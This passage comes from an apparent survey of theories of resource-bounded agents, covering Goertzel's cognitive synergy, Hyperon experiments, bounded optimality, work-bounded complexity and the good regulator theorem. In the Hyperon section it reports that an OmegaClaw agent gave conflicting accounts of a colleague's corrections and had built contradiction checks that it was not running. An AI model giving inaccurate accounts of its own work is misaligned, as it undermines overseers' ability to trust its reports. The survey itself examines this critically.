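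The index's maximum also depends on the number of bands. Each situation counts in at most two of them, so with equal weights the index cannot exceed 1 with two bands or 0.2 with ten. Goertzel suggests bands of equal width but doesn't specify their number or weights, and without these an index of 0.3 could mean strong or weak synergy.

A more serious gap is that the index does not require the processes to help each other. The numbers in the table would be the same if the two processes could not exchange information. Combining separate problem-solvers can improve results because they fail on different problems. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, for example, Case and Danger combined a purely symbolic program with a neural one on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning. The pair scored 31.53 per cent on the competition leaderboard, better than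 either program alone. But such a gain does not require either program to use the other's half-finished work, which is what cognitive synergy is supposed to add.

### When a detour costs less

The paper's second conjecture is about which processes can help each other. If two processes have a lot of synergy and the agent's resources are limited, Goertzel expects to find many ways to map parts of one's work onto the other's that need little computation and keep the main structure, but far fewer that need little computation and preserve everything. Two processes that work in almost the same way will probably get stuck on the same problems, while two with nothing in common can't use each other's partial results.

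The third conjecture takes into account how much computation thinking requires, using category theory, the mathematics of structures and the mappings between them. For any stretch of the agent's thinking $X$, let $F_A(X)$ be the closest version of it that uses only process $A$. This version may require a great deal of computation, for instance if $A$ is logical inference and $X$ involves vision. Goertzel conjectures that two processes with significant synergy are likely to have a consistent translation in each direction, meaning that translating and then taking the corresponding step gives the same result as taking the step and then translating.

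The results of the two routes agree, but their costs can differ greatly. To get from $X$ to a further conclusion $Y$ within process $A$, it will often be much cheaper to go through process $B$:

$$\text{cost}(A\to B)+\text{cost}(X\to Y\text{ in }B)+\text{cost}(B\to A)\;\ll\;\text{cost}(X\to Y\text{ in }A)$$

Goertzel illustrates this with an agent that has concluded that Bob is nice but not yet that he is helpful. Suppose inference would take 100 units of computation to reach the second conclusion. Translating the problem into a form that evolutionary program learning can use takes 5 units, solving it there takes 30, and translating the answer back takes 5, for a total of 40 units, 60 fewer than inference alone.

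People used logarithm tables for the same reason. To multiply two long numbers by hand, they looked up the logarithms, added them, and looked up the number whose logarithm was the sum. The translation is consistent because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Positive numbers under multiplication have exactly the same structure as their logarithms under addition, yet adding takes much less work than multiplying. The second conjecture must therefore be about the steps of the work, since two methods can always give the same results without getting stuck on the same problems.

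Goertzel applies the same idea to larger parts of a mind. When conscious thought gets stuck, a person may leave a problem alone and have the answer come to mind later. On this account, unconscious processing used fewer resources than further conscious reasoning would have. Someone stuck on a decision can similarly ask what another person would do. These are suggestions about people, and Goertzel does not measure the resources either method uses.

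In *A Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy*, a conference version of the work, Goertzel (2017) proposes that synergy corresponds to the cost inequality. But the inequality and the index can disagree. If process $A$ makes slow but certain progress at a cost of 100, a detour at a cost of 40 satisfies the inequality even if neither process is stuck. And if $A$ is stuck while $B$ is not, the situation counts toward the index even if translation would cost 1,000.

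All three statements remain conjectures, and words such as "often" and "likely" make them hard to refute. Goertzel thinks rigorous theorems close to the second one exist, but that finding them needs much more investigation. He also suspects that the conjectures would hold in some form without many of the model's assumptions, which include the hypergraph memory. If so, it may be enough to assume that an agent has several processes with different strengths and can translate between them with little computation. That is still an assumption about the agent's internal structure, but a much weaker one than a complete architecture.

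### The cost of coordination

One objection to cognitive synergy is that running several processes together takes resources. The inequality includes the resources used for translation, but an agent also needs resources to detect that a process is stuck, decide which other process to try, and recover if that one fails too.

Suppose program learning solves Bob's case with probability $q$. When it fails, the agent has already spent 35 units on translation and the attempt, and still has to pay 100 for inference. The expected cost of trying the detour is

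$$40q+135(1-q)$$

which is less than 100 only if $q$ is above about 0.37. A controller that often chooses the wrong helper would do better not to look for one.

An agent also has to check for stuck processes when there are none. If one problem in ten allows a detour that saves 60 units of computation, detours save an average of 6 units per problem. If detecting these cases takes more than 6 units per problem, an agent with inference alone uses less computation.

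A shared memory can reduce some of this overhead. Five processes that exchange work directly need 20 one-way translators, since each sends work to four others. If they all read and write a common format, they need only ten, two for each process. This is a good argument for something like the Atomspace, although translating everything into one format may lose the special representations that made each process efficient.

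Developers face a separate problem when they build such an agent. Goertzel (2026), in *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, writes that even a component that works in a small test needs a lot of adjustment before it works at scale, and that adjusting dozens of them at once in a single agent "becomes an intractable global optimization problem". He proposes adding and testing one component at a time. This is a problem with building the agent, so it doesn't show that a finished agent of this kind would be inefficient.

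### The processes in PrimeAGI

The intended example is PrimeAGI, a design that Goertzel and colleagues were building on OpenCog. Its main processes are:

- Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), which draws uncertain conclusions from facts and rules.
- MOSES, which learns programs by evolution, changing candidate programs and keeping the better ones.
- A pattern miner, which looks for informative combinations of Atoms in the memory.
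- Clustering and concept blending, which form new concepts out of existing ones.
- Economic Attention Networks (ECAN), which gives each Atom a short-term and a long-term importance and spreads importance along links, using equations modelled on an economy.

The pattern miner, PLN and MOSES can each extend the same pattern in a different way. Given "tomato plant with yellow leaves", the pattern miner might find that such plants often stand near the door. PLN could combine the pattern with a rule about draughts, while MOSES could evolve a small program that predicts which plants will be affected next. If one process finds nothing useful, the system can pass the pattern to another. If all three lack material, clustering or blending can supply new concepts.

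The Curry–Howard correspondence is a mathematical result that matches proofs with programs. Goertzel says it underlies synergy in PrimeAGI by giving an exact mapping between the steps of running programs and those of logical inference. This seems to conflict with the second conjecture, under which processes with a lot of synergy should have relatively few exact mappings between them. The two could still be consistent if the exact mappings require a lot of computation, or if the processes use them to search for different things.

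Goertzel calls the arguments about PrimeAGI "somewhat 'hand-wavy'" and says that precise ones would need a detailed analysis of each process. Nobody had yet systematically studied the synergy between clustering and blending. Work to convert PrimeAGI's processes to the PGMC method was under way in 2017, but they did not yet use it systematically to choose their steps, so PrimeAGI's performance at that time did not test the PGMC model.

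### Two experiments on attention and inference

Before the formal model appeared, two experiments tested whether ECAN could help PLN. A logic program like PLN can combine its facts in a huge number of ways, most of them pointless. ECAN was meant to direct PLN to the important Atoms, and useful conclusions would in turn raise the importance of the Atoms involved.

*Guiding Probabilistic Logical Inference with Nonlinear Dynamical Attention Allocation* (Harrigan, Goertzel and colleagues, 2014) used two standard problems from research on Markov logic networks, another method for reasoning under uncertainty. In the "smokes" problem, the task is to estimate who is likely to have cancer, given facts about smoking and friendship in a small group. PLN's probabilities were 0.62 for Edward, 0.50 for Anna, and 0.45 for both Bob and Frank. The Markov method gave 0.75, 0.65, 0.50 and 0.45 for the same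 four people, so the two methods roughly agreed on the order.

The other problem was to sort research papers into categories by their authors and citations. The full version has about 430,000 pieces of evidence, and a smaller one has 1,000. Human raters agree on 72 per cent of papers. Simple statistical methods and the Markov method both reach about 66 per cent. Harrigan and colleagues gave no accuracy figure for PLN on this problem.

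ECAN did little to help PLN on either problem. Harrigan and colleagues suggested that there was too little irrelevant information for ECAN to filter out, and predicted that it would help if someone added facts unrelated to the question.

Goertzel, Belachew and colleagues tested this on the smokes problem in *Controlling combinatorial explosion in inference via synergy with nonlinear-dynamical attention allocation* (2016). They added a varying number of random smokers, each with five associated people. They gave the new statements about smoking a strength of 0.2 and those about friendship a strength of 0.85. In each cycle, PLN took five inference steps and ECAN updated the importance of the Atoms once. PLN favoured important Atoms as starting points. When it reached a surprising conclusion, such as that Bob was much more likely to smoke than the average person, the importance of that conclusion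 rose and spread to related Atoms.

The average number of cycles needed to reach the right conclusions, over 100 runs at each noise level, was somewhat erratic, but it stayed in about the same range as noise increased beyond a very low level. Without ECAN, PLN failed to reach these conclusions when there was any appreciable noise, although in principle it would have reached them given a huge amount of time.

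Attention could make such a difference by reducing the number of combinations to try. A rule that combines two Atoms has a million ordered pairs to try in a memory of 1,000 Atoms, but only 900 in a set of 30. Goertzel and colleagues had to limit the attentional focus, the set of most important Atoms, to 30 because under the earlier rule it sometimes grew so large that inference became slow and noisy. They also had to rebalance the equations for importance, which had made the system erratic. Coordinating even two processes on a toy problem therefore took some tuning.

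The result supports the idea that attention can greatly reduce the work of inference, but it is weaker evidence for synergy in Goertzel's sense. The experimenters had designed the noise to suit ECAN, and they compared the complete feedback loop with no attention. A one-way filter might have done as well, as might a search that skips many irrelevant facts by working backwards from the question. They also counted cycles, not computing time, so the results do not show how much time the attention updates took. And ECAN cannot answer a question about cancer by itself, so this was not a case of one process solving a problem that another was stuck on.

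### Hyperon and PRIMUS

Hyperon is the successor to OpenCog. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) is an informal overview by the group that was building it. PRIMUS, the cognitive architecture that guides much of the work, keeps OpenCog's central idea of several different processes sharing a memory. By early December 2025, Goertzel had released a white paper on the combination of Hyperon and PRIMUS, according to MEXC's *SingularityNET Reveals Unified Framework for AGI With Hyperon and PRIMUS* (2025).

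In PRIMUS, one loop pursues the agent's current goals while another works in the background, refining knowledge and looking for patterns. Knowt's *Hyperon AGI and ASI Whitepaper Study Notes* list pilot applications in games, social robots, bioinformatics and mathematics, but give no test results. Some components were still at an early stage. In *ActPC-Geom*, Goertzel (2025) proposed a method for joining neural and symbolic learning and called it "speculative".

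OmegaClaw is the first Hyperon agent that ordinary people can easily talk to. A large language model conducts its conversations and, according to the developers' guide *Build Agentverse agents and connect them to OmegaClaw*, also directs two logic engines, one of which is PLN. A learned model therefore helps choose what the agent thinks about, rather than leaving the choice entirely to a controller that mines the agent's history, as in PGMC. In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, Goertzel says the agent makes rather light use of Hyperon's symbolic reasoning and does not yet have sophisticated control of inference.

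The evidence in that article is a conversation in which Goertzel gave an OmegaClaw agent a mathematical paper on honesty, written largely by language models. The agent objected that a mind with separate compartments cannot detect contradictions between them, and cited an occasion when a colleague had exposed errors in its beliefs about itself. Goertzel accepted the objection and revised the paper.

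Goertzel found this impressive, but the conversation had no control condition, such as the same language model without the symbolic memory. The agent's reports also need checking. In one message it said that a colleague's challenge had exposed five inflated beliefs out of seven, and in another that the colleague had caught two. When Goertzel later asked about changes to its code, it said it had built new checks for contradictions but was not running them in its main loop.

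Better tests were still being planned in 2026. Goertzel wrote that the team did not yet have a set of tasks to measure whether a new mechanism makes the whole system more intelligent, and proposed a range of environments, including a maze, a robot garden and a virtual laboratory. The tests would also record the resources used. For example, a group of agents that sends ten times as many messages to produce the same result should get a worse score.

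The proposal includes a much more direct test of synergy than the 2017 index. To study mechanisms X, Y and Z, the experimenters would run the system with none of them, with each alone, with each pair and with all three. Suppose the system scores 40 with neither X nor Y, 46 with X, 44 with Y and 58 with both. Separately, the mechanisms add 6 and 4 points, but together they add 18, so 8 points come from the combination. If the score with both were 47, they would be interfering with each other. The test doesn't require an estimate of stuckness, and it also works for agents without a hypergraph. If the experimenters hold total computing time fixed, the score already accounts for the computing time spent on coordination.

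The main obstacle is the number of runs, because three mechanisms have 8 combinations and 20 have more than a million. Adding one mechanism at a time takes far fewer runs, but could miss a benefit that appears only when all 20 work together. Goertzel replies that a good component should improve at least some of the measurements when it is added, even if its full benefit comes later. He also accepts that the PRIMUS mechanisms "might fail to synergize".

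## General theories that count computation without fixing an architecture

In his models, Goertzel assumes that an agent has a memory and several processes that act on it. Other theorists who study agents with limited computation assume much less, sometimes only that the agent is a program that runs on some machine.

### The best program for a given machine

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) starts from a weakness in the usual idea of rationality. A perfectly rational chess player always makes the best move, but no real computer can find that move before the clock runs out. A program that searches every line of play would eventually find it, but might take $10^{50}$ times too long.

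An agent that tries to choose the calculations that lead to the best move within a time limit must spend some of that time choosing, and this choice is often harder than the original decision. Goertzel's controllers, which search the agent's past for promising steps of thought, have the same problem. Russell and Subramanian avoid it by comparing whole programs, so each program's score already reflects any time it spends choosing calculations.

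In their definition, a machine $M$ runs a program $l$ one time step at a time. In each step it takes in the latest observation, updates the program's internal state and outputs an action, which may be empty if the program is still calculating. $V(l,M,\mathbf E)$ is the expected utility of everything that follows, averaged over a set of environments $\mathbf E$ whose probabilities the designer supplies. A program is boundedly optimal if no other program for the same machine has a higher value:

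$$l_{\text{opt}}=\arg\max_{l\in\mathcal L_M}V(l,M,\mathbf E)$$

$\mathcal L_M$ is the set of all programs that $M$ can run. Russell and Subramanian use "architecture" for the computer $M$, not for a cognitive architecture. Their definition does not require the program to have separate memories, make plans or reason.

A best program always exists because the set of programs is finite. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. At least one of them gets the best expected results in tournament chess against a given group of grandmasters, but nobody knows which. Unlike AIXI, the definition sets a standard that some program on the machine can meet, but it gives no method for finding that program. Someone must also choose the environments and the utility function, as with Goertzel's measures.

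### Sorting letters against the clock

Russell and Subramanian used a much simpler problem to prove that particular programs are optimal. In it, an automatic mail sorter reads the postcode on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. Its program is a fixed sequence of decision procedures, such as neural networks of different sizes, each with a known running time and a known chance of being right. When the next letter arrives, the sorter acts on the answer of the most accurate procedure that has finished.

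If the time of the next arrival is known, the best program runs only the most accurate procedure that finishes in time. A single procedure is also best if there is no deadline but each second that passes reduces utility by a fixed amount. If the deadline is uncertain, a sequence of procedures can do better.

Suppose the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds. A quick network takes one second and is right half the time, while a slow one takes five seconds and is right 90 per cent of the time. The quick network alone finishes in time for 90 per cent of letters and sorts 45 per cent correctly. The slow network alone finishes in time for half the letters and also sorts 45 per cent correctly. If the machine runs the quick network and then the slow one, it uses the quick answer when the deadline falls between one and six seconds, and the slow answer after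 that:

$$0.5\times0.5+0.4\times0.9=0.61$$

Choosing a sequence gets harder with more procedures. Even if procedures always run in order of increasing accuracy, 40 procedures allow $2^{40}$ sequences, about a trillion. Russell and Subramanian proved that building long sequences from the best short ones finds an optimal sequence in a number of steps proportional to $n^2L$, where $n$ is the number of procedures and $L$ is their total running time. For 40 procedures that take 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 40 seconds, $n^2L$ is about 1.3 million.

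They tested the method in a simulation with 40 such networks. Accuracy rose with running time, from 59 per cent after one second to 99 per cent after five, and then levelled off. The best sequence and the best single network both performed best when letters arrived every ten seconds on average. At that rate the sequence achieved about 7 per cent more utility than the single network on the same hardware. In a further test, its advantage grew as arrival times became more variable.

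The theorems assume that each letter is a fresh problem and that the designer knows every running time, every accuracy and the distribution of arrival times. Russell and Subramanian relax some of these assumptions by letting the machine learn its procedures and their accuracies from examples. If each learned procedure is within 0.02 of the best possible for its running time, and each accuracy estimate is within 0.01 of the truth, the resulting program falls short of the optimum by at most $0.02+2\times0.01=0.04$.

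The assumption about the program's form matters more for Goertzel's claim. The definition of bounded optimality covers every program, but the theorems about the mail sorter cover only lists of ready-made procedures on a machine that remembers the best answer so far, which is already a small architecture. A program whose slow network started from the quick network's partial results might beat the "optimal" sequence. Russell and Subramanian leave such cases to future work.

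### What an unknown deadline costs

Strict bounded optimality is fragile, because a little more memory or a slightly faster processor can make a different program the best one. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a weaker property, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program $l$ has it if there are constants $k$ and $n_0$ such that, for every rival $l'$ and every $n>n_0$,

$$V^*(l,kM,n,\mathbf E)\;\ge\;V^*(l',M,n,\mathbf E)$$

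Here $n$ measures the complexity of the environment, $V^*$ is the program's worst result in any environment of that complexity, and $kM$ is a machine $k$ times as fast as $M$ (or with $k$ times the memory). In other words, a faster machine would make up for whatever the program lacks, at least in sufficiently complex environments.

With this definition, one program can handle any deadline. It runs the best program for a deadline of one second, then the best programs for two, four, eight seconds and so on, and keeps the best answer it has found. Suppose the deadline turns out to be five seconds, and a rival program was designed for exactly that deadline. The eight-second program is at least as good as the rival, but running the sequence through to its end takes $1+2+4+8=15$ seconds. A machine four times as fast finishes in 3.75 seconds, within the deadline.

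The same argument works for every deadline. The next power of two is less than twice the deadline, and all the earlier attempts together take less time than the last one, so a factor of four is enough.

A factor of four is tiny compared with the $2^l$ in the running time of AIXI*tl*, but the construction must be supplied with a good program for every deadline, whereas AIXI*tl* finds its own candidates. If the supplied programs are optimal only on a machine ten times as fast, the combined factor is 40. If there is no signal when time is up, the program must also be given a stopping threshold for answer quality in advance. The definition places no limit on the constant $k$, though Russell and Subramanian say they would be happy with an asymptotically optimal program "unless $k$ were enormous".

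### Least work, depth and grasp

Few real agents are boundedly optimal, so a theory also needs a way to compare agents that fall short. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) compares them by the work they need for the same achievement. It uses a reference machine only to measure the length of descriptions. It measures work in the system under study, where the theorist states which operations count. A chess problem therefore has the same description length for a novice and an expert, although the expert may need far less work to solve it.

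A system starts in a state $r$, which includes everything it has stored, such as its program, its trained weights or a book of chess openings. It receives a task and possibly some extra input $p$, such as a hint. The least work needed to reach a performance level $q$ with a hint of at most $\lambda$ symbols is

$$w_r^{q}(\lambda)=\min\{\text{work of a run that reaches } q \text{ with } |p|\le\lambda\}$$

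and it is infinite if no hint that short is enough.

Sunehag illustrates this with a search for a hidden bit string. Suppose the string is 20 ones, and the system can test whether a candidate is correct. It tests candidates in numerical order, so the right one comes last. Without a hint, the search takes $2^{20}$ (1,048,576) tests. A hint that gives the first ten bits reduces this to $2^{10}$ (1,024), and one that gives all 20 bits reduces it to a single test.

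One can also fix the work budget and calculate the shortest hint the system needs. With a budget of 1,000 tests, a ten-bit hint is slightly too short, so the system needs eleven bits. Sunehag calls this minimum the work-bounded complexity of the target. The calculation includes the work of finding a good hint only if the system finds the hint itself.

*Depth* is the least work needed when the hint may be only slightly longer than the shortest description of an acceptable answer. The idea extends Charles Bennett's notion of logical depth. A short program can describe the hidden string as "the one that passes the test", however long the string is. A 20-bit string is probably shorter than this program, so the hint could simply contain the string. But if the string has 1,000 bits and the permitted hint has 200, the search procedure still has at least $2^{800}$ candidates to test. The answer is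 simple to describe but very deep for this system. A cleverer procedure might need far less work, so the figure does not measure the problem's difficulty for every method.

*Grasp* is the set of performance levels a system can reach at each budget of work, with the length of the hint held fixed. If one chess program plays better with a second per move and another plays better with an hour, neither has the better grasp overall. Because grasp keeps performance and work separate, a useless agent cannot get a high score by doing almost no work, as it can with efficient pragmatic general intelligence.

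For systems that choose at random, Sunehag also fixes how reliable the result must be. Suppose one system solves a problem in one attempt out of ten and another in four out of ten, and each attempt takes the same work. To have a 90 per cent chance of success, the first system needs a budget for 22 attempts and the second needs five.

Sunehag also proves a limit that applies to very different kinds of bounded systems, provided a computer can list their possible runs. Within any fixed budget, such a system can produce only finitely many answers from hints of a given length, so one can define a task that accepts only other answers. Repeating this for larger and larger budgets gives a series of tasks that have short descriptions, but the system cannot complete any of them within the budget used to define that task. A single series can even work for an infinite family of systems, if a computer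 can list the family and its runs. At any given budget, each system then fails every task beyond some point in the series.

The proof assumes nothing about how the systems are organised and does not depend on any unproved conjecture about which problems are hard. However, it uses tasks built to make the systems fail, so it gives little indication of how much computation chess or medicine requires.

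### Work done in advance

A system can also store something that saves work later. Sunehag calls a stored difference *work-reducing information* if it lowers the least work for a task while everything else stays the same. If $r^+$ is the state with the stored item and $r^-$ the state with some stated alternative in its place, the saving is

$$w_{r^-}^{q}(\lambda)-w_{r^+}^{q}(\lambda)$$

A table of chess endgames is one example, but the stored item can also be small, as in this case from cellular automata. Each cell in a row contains 0 or 1. At every step, a cell's new value is the sum of its own value and its right-hand neighbour's, with $1+1$ counted as 0. Finding one cell's value after $T$ steps by simulation takes $T(T+1)/2$ updates, which is 524,800 for 1,024 steps.

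There is a much shorter way. After two steps, the cell's value is the sum of its own original value, its neighbour's value twice, and the value two places to the right. The neighbour's two contributions cancel. The same cancellation happens each time the number of steps doubles, so after $2^n$ steps

$$a_i(2^n)=a_i(0)\oplus a_{i+2^n}(0)$$

where $a_i(t)$ is the value of cell $i$ after $t$ steps and $\oplus$ is the sum just described. For 1,024 steps, a program only has to add two of the original values. Its work is still proportional to $T$, because Sunehag counts the movement of the reading head from one cell to the other. The program has a fixed length and stores no results from earlier problems.

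An agent can also save work by remembering where it stopped. Suppose a string grows one bit at a time, and after each addition the agent must report whether the number of ones is odd or even. Recounting from the beginning takes $n+1$ steps for a string of $n$ bits. An agent that keeps its last answer and its place in the string needs two steps each time. Over 100 additions, recounting takes 5,150 steps and remembering takes 200. The two coin-game players with an identical policy $\pi$ differed in the same way, and the step count here reflects that difference.

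Sunehag treats finding the useful item as a separate task, whose depth is called the *acquisition depth*. One possible method tries every routine up to a certain length on a set of training tasks and keeps the one that needs the least total work. Because some routines may never finish, the method alternates their steps with those of an exhaustive search that is sure to succeed.

The chosen routine needs no more total work on the training tasks than the exhaustive search, but it may not help with other tasks. The number of candidates doubles with each extra bit of permitted length. Checking a routine can also cancel the work it saves. If the agent verifies the automaton shortcut by simulating every step, it still performs all 524,800 updates. The shortcut saves work only if the agent has some other reason to trust it, such as a proof.

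Sunehag applies the same accounting to an agent whose stored state changes as it acts. The state may contain programs, learned parameters, data and unfinished calculations. The weights of a trained model count as a store of earlier work. The agent's work includes reading observations, updating beliefs and choosing what to compute. Its storage has a fixed limit, so an item that helps with the present task may be a bad use of space over the agent's lifetime.

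Suppose an index takes 300 units of work to build and 4 units per task to maintain, and saves 10 units on every task. The net saving is 6 units per task, which recovers the work of building it after 50 tasks. If the index helps only on tasks 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it helps ten times in the first thousand tasks, saving 100 units but taking 4,300 to build and maintain. Calculations like this compare proposed plans but do not generate them, and they require some knowledge of the tasks ahead.

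### Agents smaller than their world

Memory can limit an agent even when its computing time is unlimited. According to the big world hypothesis, the world always contains more than an agent can learn, so the agent should keep adapting instead of settling on one solution. Researchers often impose the limit themselves, for example by capping how much the agent can store. Lewandowski and colleagues instead treat the agent as a finite region of a larger computation, so the limit follows from the agent's position inside the world. However large the agent is, it has finitely many internal states and cannot produce every possible pattern of behaviour.

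They measure adaptability by interactivity, which is high when an agent's behaviour is complex but predictable from its own past. If $K(x)$ is again the length of the shortest program for $x$, and $K(x\mid y)$ is the corresponding length when the program also has access to $y$, then

$$\text{interactivity}=K(\text{future behaviour})-K(\text{future behaviour}\mid\text{past behaviour})$$

An agent that repeats one action forever scores close to zero, because a short program describes its future even without the past. An agent that tosses coins also scores close to zero, because its past does not help describe its future.

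The measure does not quite capture adaptation. An agent that recites a random 1,000-bit passage it has recited before scores about 1,000, although it learns nothing. Lewandowski and colleagues themselves call the link between interactivity and adaptive ability speculative.

Because no program can compute $K$ in general, Lewandowski and colleagues replace it with prediction errors. The agent has a predictor of its own future behaviour. The agent's score is the error the predictor would make if it stopped learning now, minus its error if it keeps learning. An agent whose predictor never changes scores zero, since the two errors are equal. They prove that if an agent seeking this score stops learning, it does worse than it could have. This follows almost directly from how they define the score, so it is weak evidence that agents with ordinary goals must learn forever.

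Their experiments use an agent that observes only its own actions and must behave in a way that a predictor can follow only if it keeps learning. In one version, the agent's policy is a deep linear network, in which every layer only adds and rescales its inputs. In the other, it is a deep network with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero and let the network represent more complicated functions.

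The linear network sustained its interactivity by producing a wave that kept changing shape. The ReLU network's score collapsed, and its actions had no predictable structure. Making the linear network deeper raised its interactivity a lot, while making it wider helped only a little. The predictor was linear in both cases, which may have favoured the linear policy.

The capacity theorem applies to both networks and gives no reason to expect one of them to fail. The difference came from their internal form and how they learned, which a theory of all agents of a given size leaves out. This supports the weaker version of Goertzel's claim, that a theory becomes more informative when it assumes some structure, although the structure here is a type of network rather than a set of memories and cognitive processes.

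### Guarantees in the long run

An agent short of computing time is uncertain even about mathematical facts it could in principle work out. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives an algorithm that assigns probabilities to such facts and improves them over time. It treats each probability as the price of a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true. It sets the prices so that no trading strategy that a computer can generate in polynomial time makes unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If distant digits of $\pi$ are too hard to predict, the algorithm learns to give each claim of the form "this digit is a 7" a probability of about 10 per cent. But no computable rule can predict how long it will take to become nearly certain of a provable statement, because such a rule would make it possible to decide which statements have proofs.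 The algorithm is also extremely slow, and it cannot direct its effort to a question that matters for a decision. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a 2020 research agenda, adds in its discussion of bounded rationality that the theory puts no upper bound on what a bounded reasoner can do and gives no useful estimate of how much computation it needs.

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) extends this approach from beliefs to decisions. Suppose an agent must choose between a reward of 0.6 and a reward equal to a remote binary digit of $\pi$. Under standard decision theory, it should calculate the digit, which may be impossible in practice. In the paper's theory, the agent faces a long series of such choices and consults a set of hypotheses, each of which specifies an option and predicts its reward. The agent's own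 estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. If a hypothesis keeps predicting more than the agent expects, the agent must keep testing it, and may go on rejecting it only if the total reward from those tests falls further and further below the total predicted. If the digits are unpredictable to the agent, it learns to take the 0.6.

An auction can produce such an agent. The hypotheses bid for control of each decision, and the winner pays what it promised and collects the actual reward, so hypotheses that promise too much run out of money. If each hypothesis needs time of order $g(t)$ in round $t$, the auction needs only slightly more. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that, apart from trivial cases, no agent can meet their standard for all hypotheses of this kind within time of order $g(t)$. In comparing their theory with bounded optimality, they note that their agents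 can be constructed in general, whereas boundedly optimal programs are usually hard to design, but that their agents need only behave sensibly in the limit. The theory therefore gives no guarantee for an agent that has to make one decision in the next ten hours.

### What the general theories have to assume

None of these theories involves cognits, a hypergraph or processes that help one another. If "useful" in Goertzel's sentence means informative, the strongest version of the 2017 claim is false. The factor of four for unknown deadlines and the limits on what a system can achieve within a budget are informative, and neither depends on how the agent's thoughts are organised.

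But all of these theories require more than the policy $\pi$. Bounded optimality requires a machine and the programs it can run. Grasp requires a stored state and a rule for counting work, the big-world theory requires a finite internal state, and the theories of induction require a limit on the running time of the traders or hypotheses. Goertzel was therefore right that a theory of bounded agents has to include something besides inputs and outputs. For many results, it is enough to assume a program with a stored state running on a particular machine, which is a far weaker assumption than a cognitive architecture.

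Defenders of architecture can reply that these theories describe what a good bounded agent achieves but little of how it is organised. De los Riscos, Corbacho and Arbib (2026), in *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence*, set out what a description of that organisation would contain. In their account, an architecture fixes an agent's parts, the links between them, and the kinds of knowledge the agent can hold and transform, but leaves open the particular algorithms and models.

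They give the example of a doctor who observes each patient, decides on a treatment, applies it and evaluates the result. This routine stays the same for years, while the doctor's knowledge changes, for instance when one disease turns out to be two. The definition of $l_{\text{opt}}$ does not show whether the best program for a medical robot would contain anything like this routine.

The gap described in the reply is real, but de los Riscos and colleagues do not fill it. They list bounded-optimal agents among the approaches they want to compare, but their paper is a first step that mainly defines the terms of the comparison and does not show that one architecture needs less computation than another. Optimal designs may also have less describable structure than defenders of architecture hope. Russell and Subramanian expected the details of such designs to be "rather arcane", with learning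 playing a large part in their discovery.

The general theories can still help to test claims about architecture. For example, Goertzel and colleagues did not count computing time in their experiment on attention and inference. To apply Sunehag's definitions, one would run the same system with and without the stored importance values, require the same accuracy, and count all the work, including the work of updating the values. If the total were lower with the values, they would be work-reducing information for that task. This test requires no theory of attention, but someone has to propose the mechanism first.

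Occasionally a general theory also implies something about how an agent should be organised. Russell and Subramanian conclude from their mail sorter example that a bounded agent in an unpredictable world should have several default behaviours, from crude and quick to slow and sophisticated. They calculated that such a mixture beats any single procedure when deadlines vary, but they had built separate procedures into the machine, so the result does not establish that an agent should consist of them.

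## Which structure to assume, and whether it can be derived

A theorem about one architecture does not apply to agents built differently, and the choice of architecture may be arbitrary, like the choice of reference machine for AIXI's prior. Theorists tend to assume the structure they have worked with most, such as hypergraphs or the rules used in Soar.

This objection still applies to universal architectures, because a theory of bounded agents concerns what they can do in limited time. Goertzel's hypergraph agent can run any program, so it can imitate any other agent that a computer can run. If it can't do something even with unlimited time, neither can any of those agents. But imitation takes extra steps, so an agent with another design might do in ten seconds what the hypergraph agent can't.

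Some theorists therefore try to prove that every capable agent must have a certain structure. Others look for structure that different designs share, or try to derive a design from resource limits. De los Riscos, Corbacho and Arbib want to compare architectures in one mathematical language, which would at least make clear the assumptions behind each one.

### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system." A regulator keeps something within bounds, as a thermostat does with room temperature. If the title were right, theorists could assume, without losing generality, that every capable agent has a model of the world.

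Conant and Ashby proved less than their title claims. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that the proof covers only some good regulators, namely those that are not unnecessarily complex. The theorem also uses a very weak notion of a model. According to Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) in *General agents contain world models*, Conant and Ashby proved that, under strong assumptions, an agent that makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy. That policy then counts as the model. But a policy that takes the same action in every state is also deterministic, even though it models nothing.

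Control theory has a stricter result, the internal model principle, which *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) compares with the older theorem. Under suitable conditions, a controller that perfectly cancels a whole class of disturbances must contain a copy of the process that generates them. For example, a feedback controller that completely cancels a steady hum must be able to generate a signal at the hum's frequency. The principle does constrain a controller's internal structure, but few general-purpose agents control anything perfectly.

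Virgo and colleagues repaired the good regulator theorem by changing what it means to have a model. In their version, an observer decides which combinations of agent state and environment state count as success. The agent is a good regulator if there is a set of successful combinations that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. The observer can then interpret the agent in state $x$ as believing that the environment is in one of the states that the set pairs with $x$. Virgo and colleagues proved that these beliefs change consistently as the agent acts and senses, provided it is also allowed to forget things, so every good regulator has a model in this sense.

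However, the model may be trivial. The theorem applies to a detective whose beliefs change with every clue as suspects are eliminated, but also to a doorstop, which has only one state and so always has the same "belief", that the door is in some acceptable condition. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that a designer of regulators should always begin by building a model.

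### The world-model theorem

A doorstop succeeds at only one task, so requiring success at many tasks rules it out. In 2021 the researcher John Wentworth, another critic of Conant and Ashby's proof, argued for "selection theorems", which let us infer something about an agent's internal structure from how well it performs. Richens and colleagues proved a strong theorem of this type.

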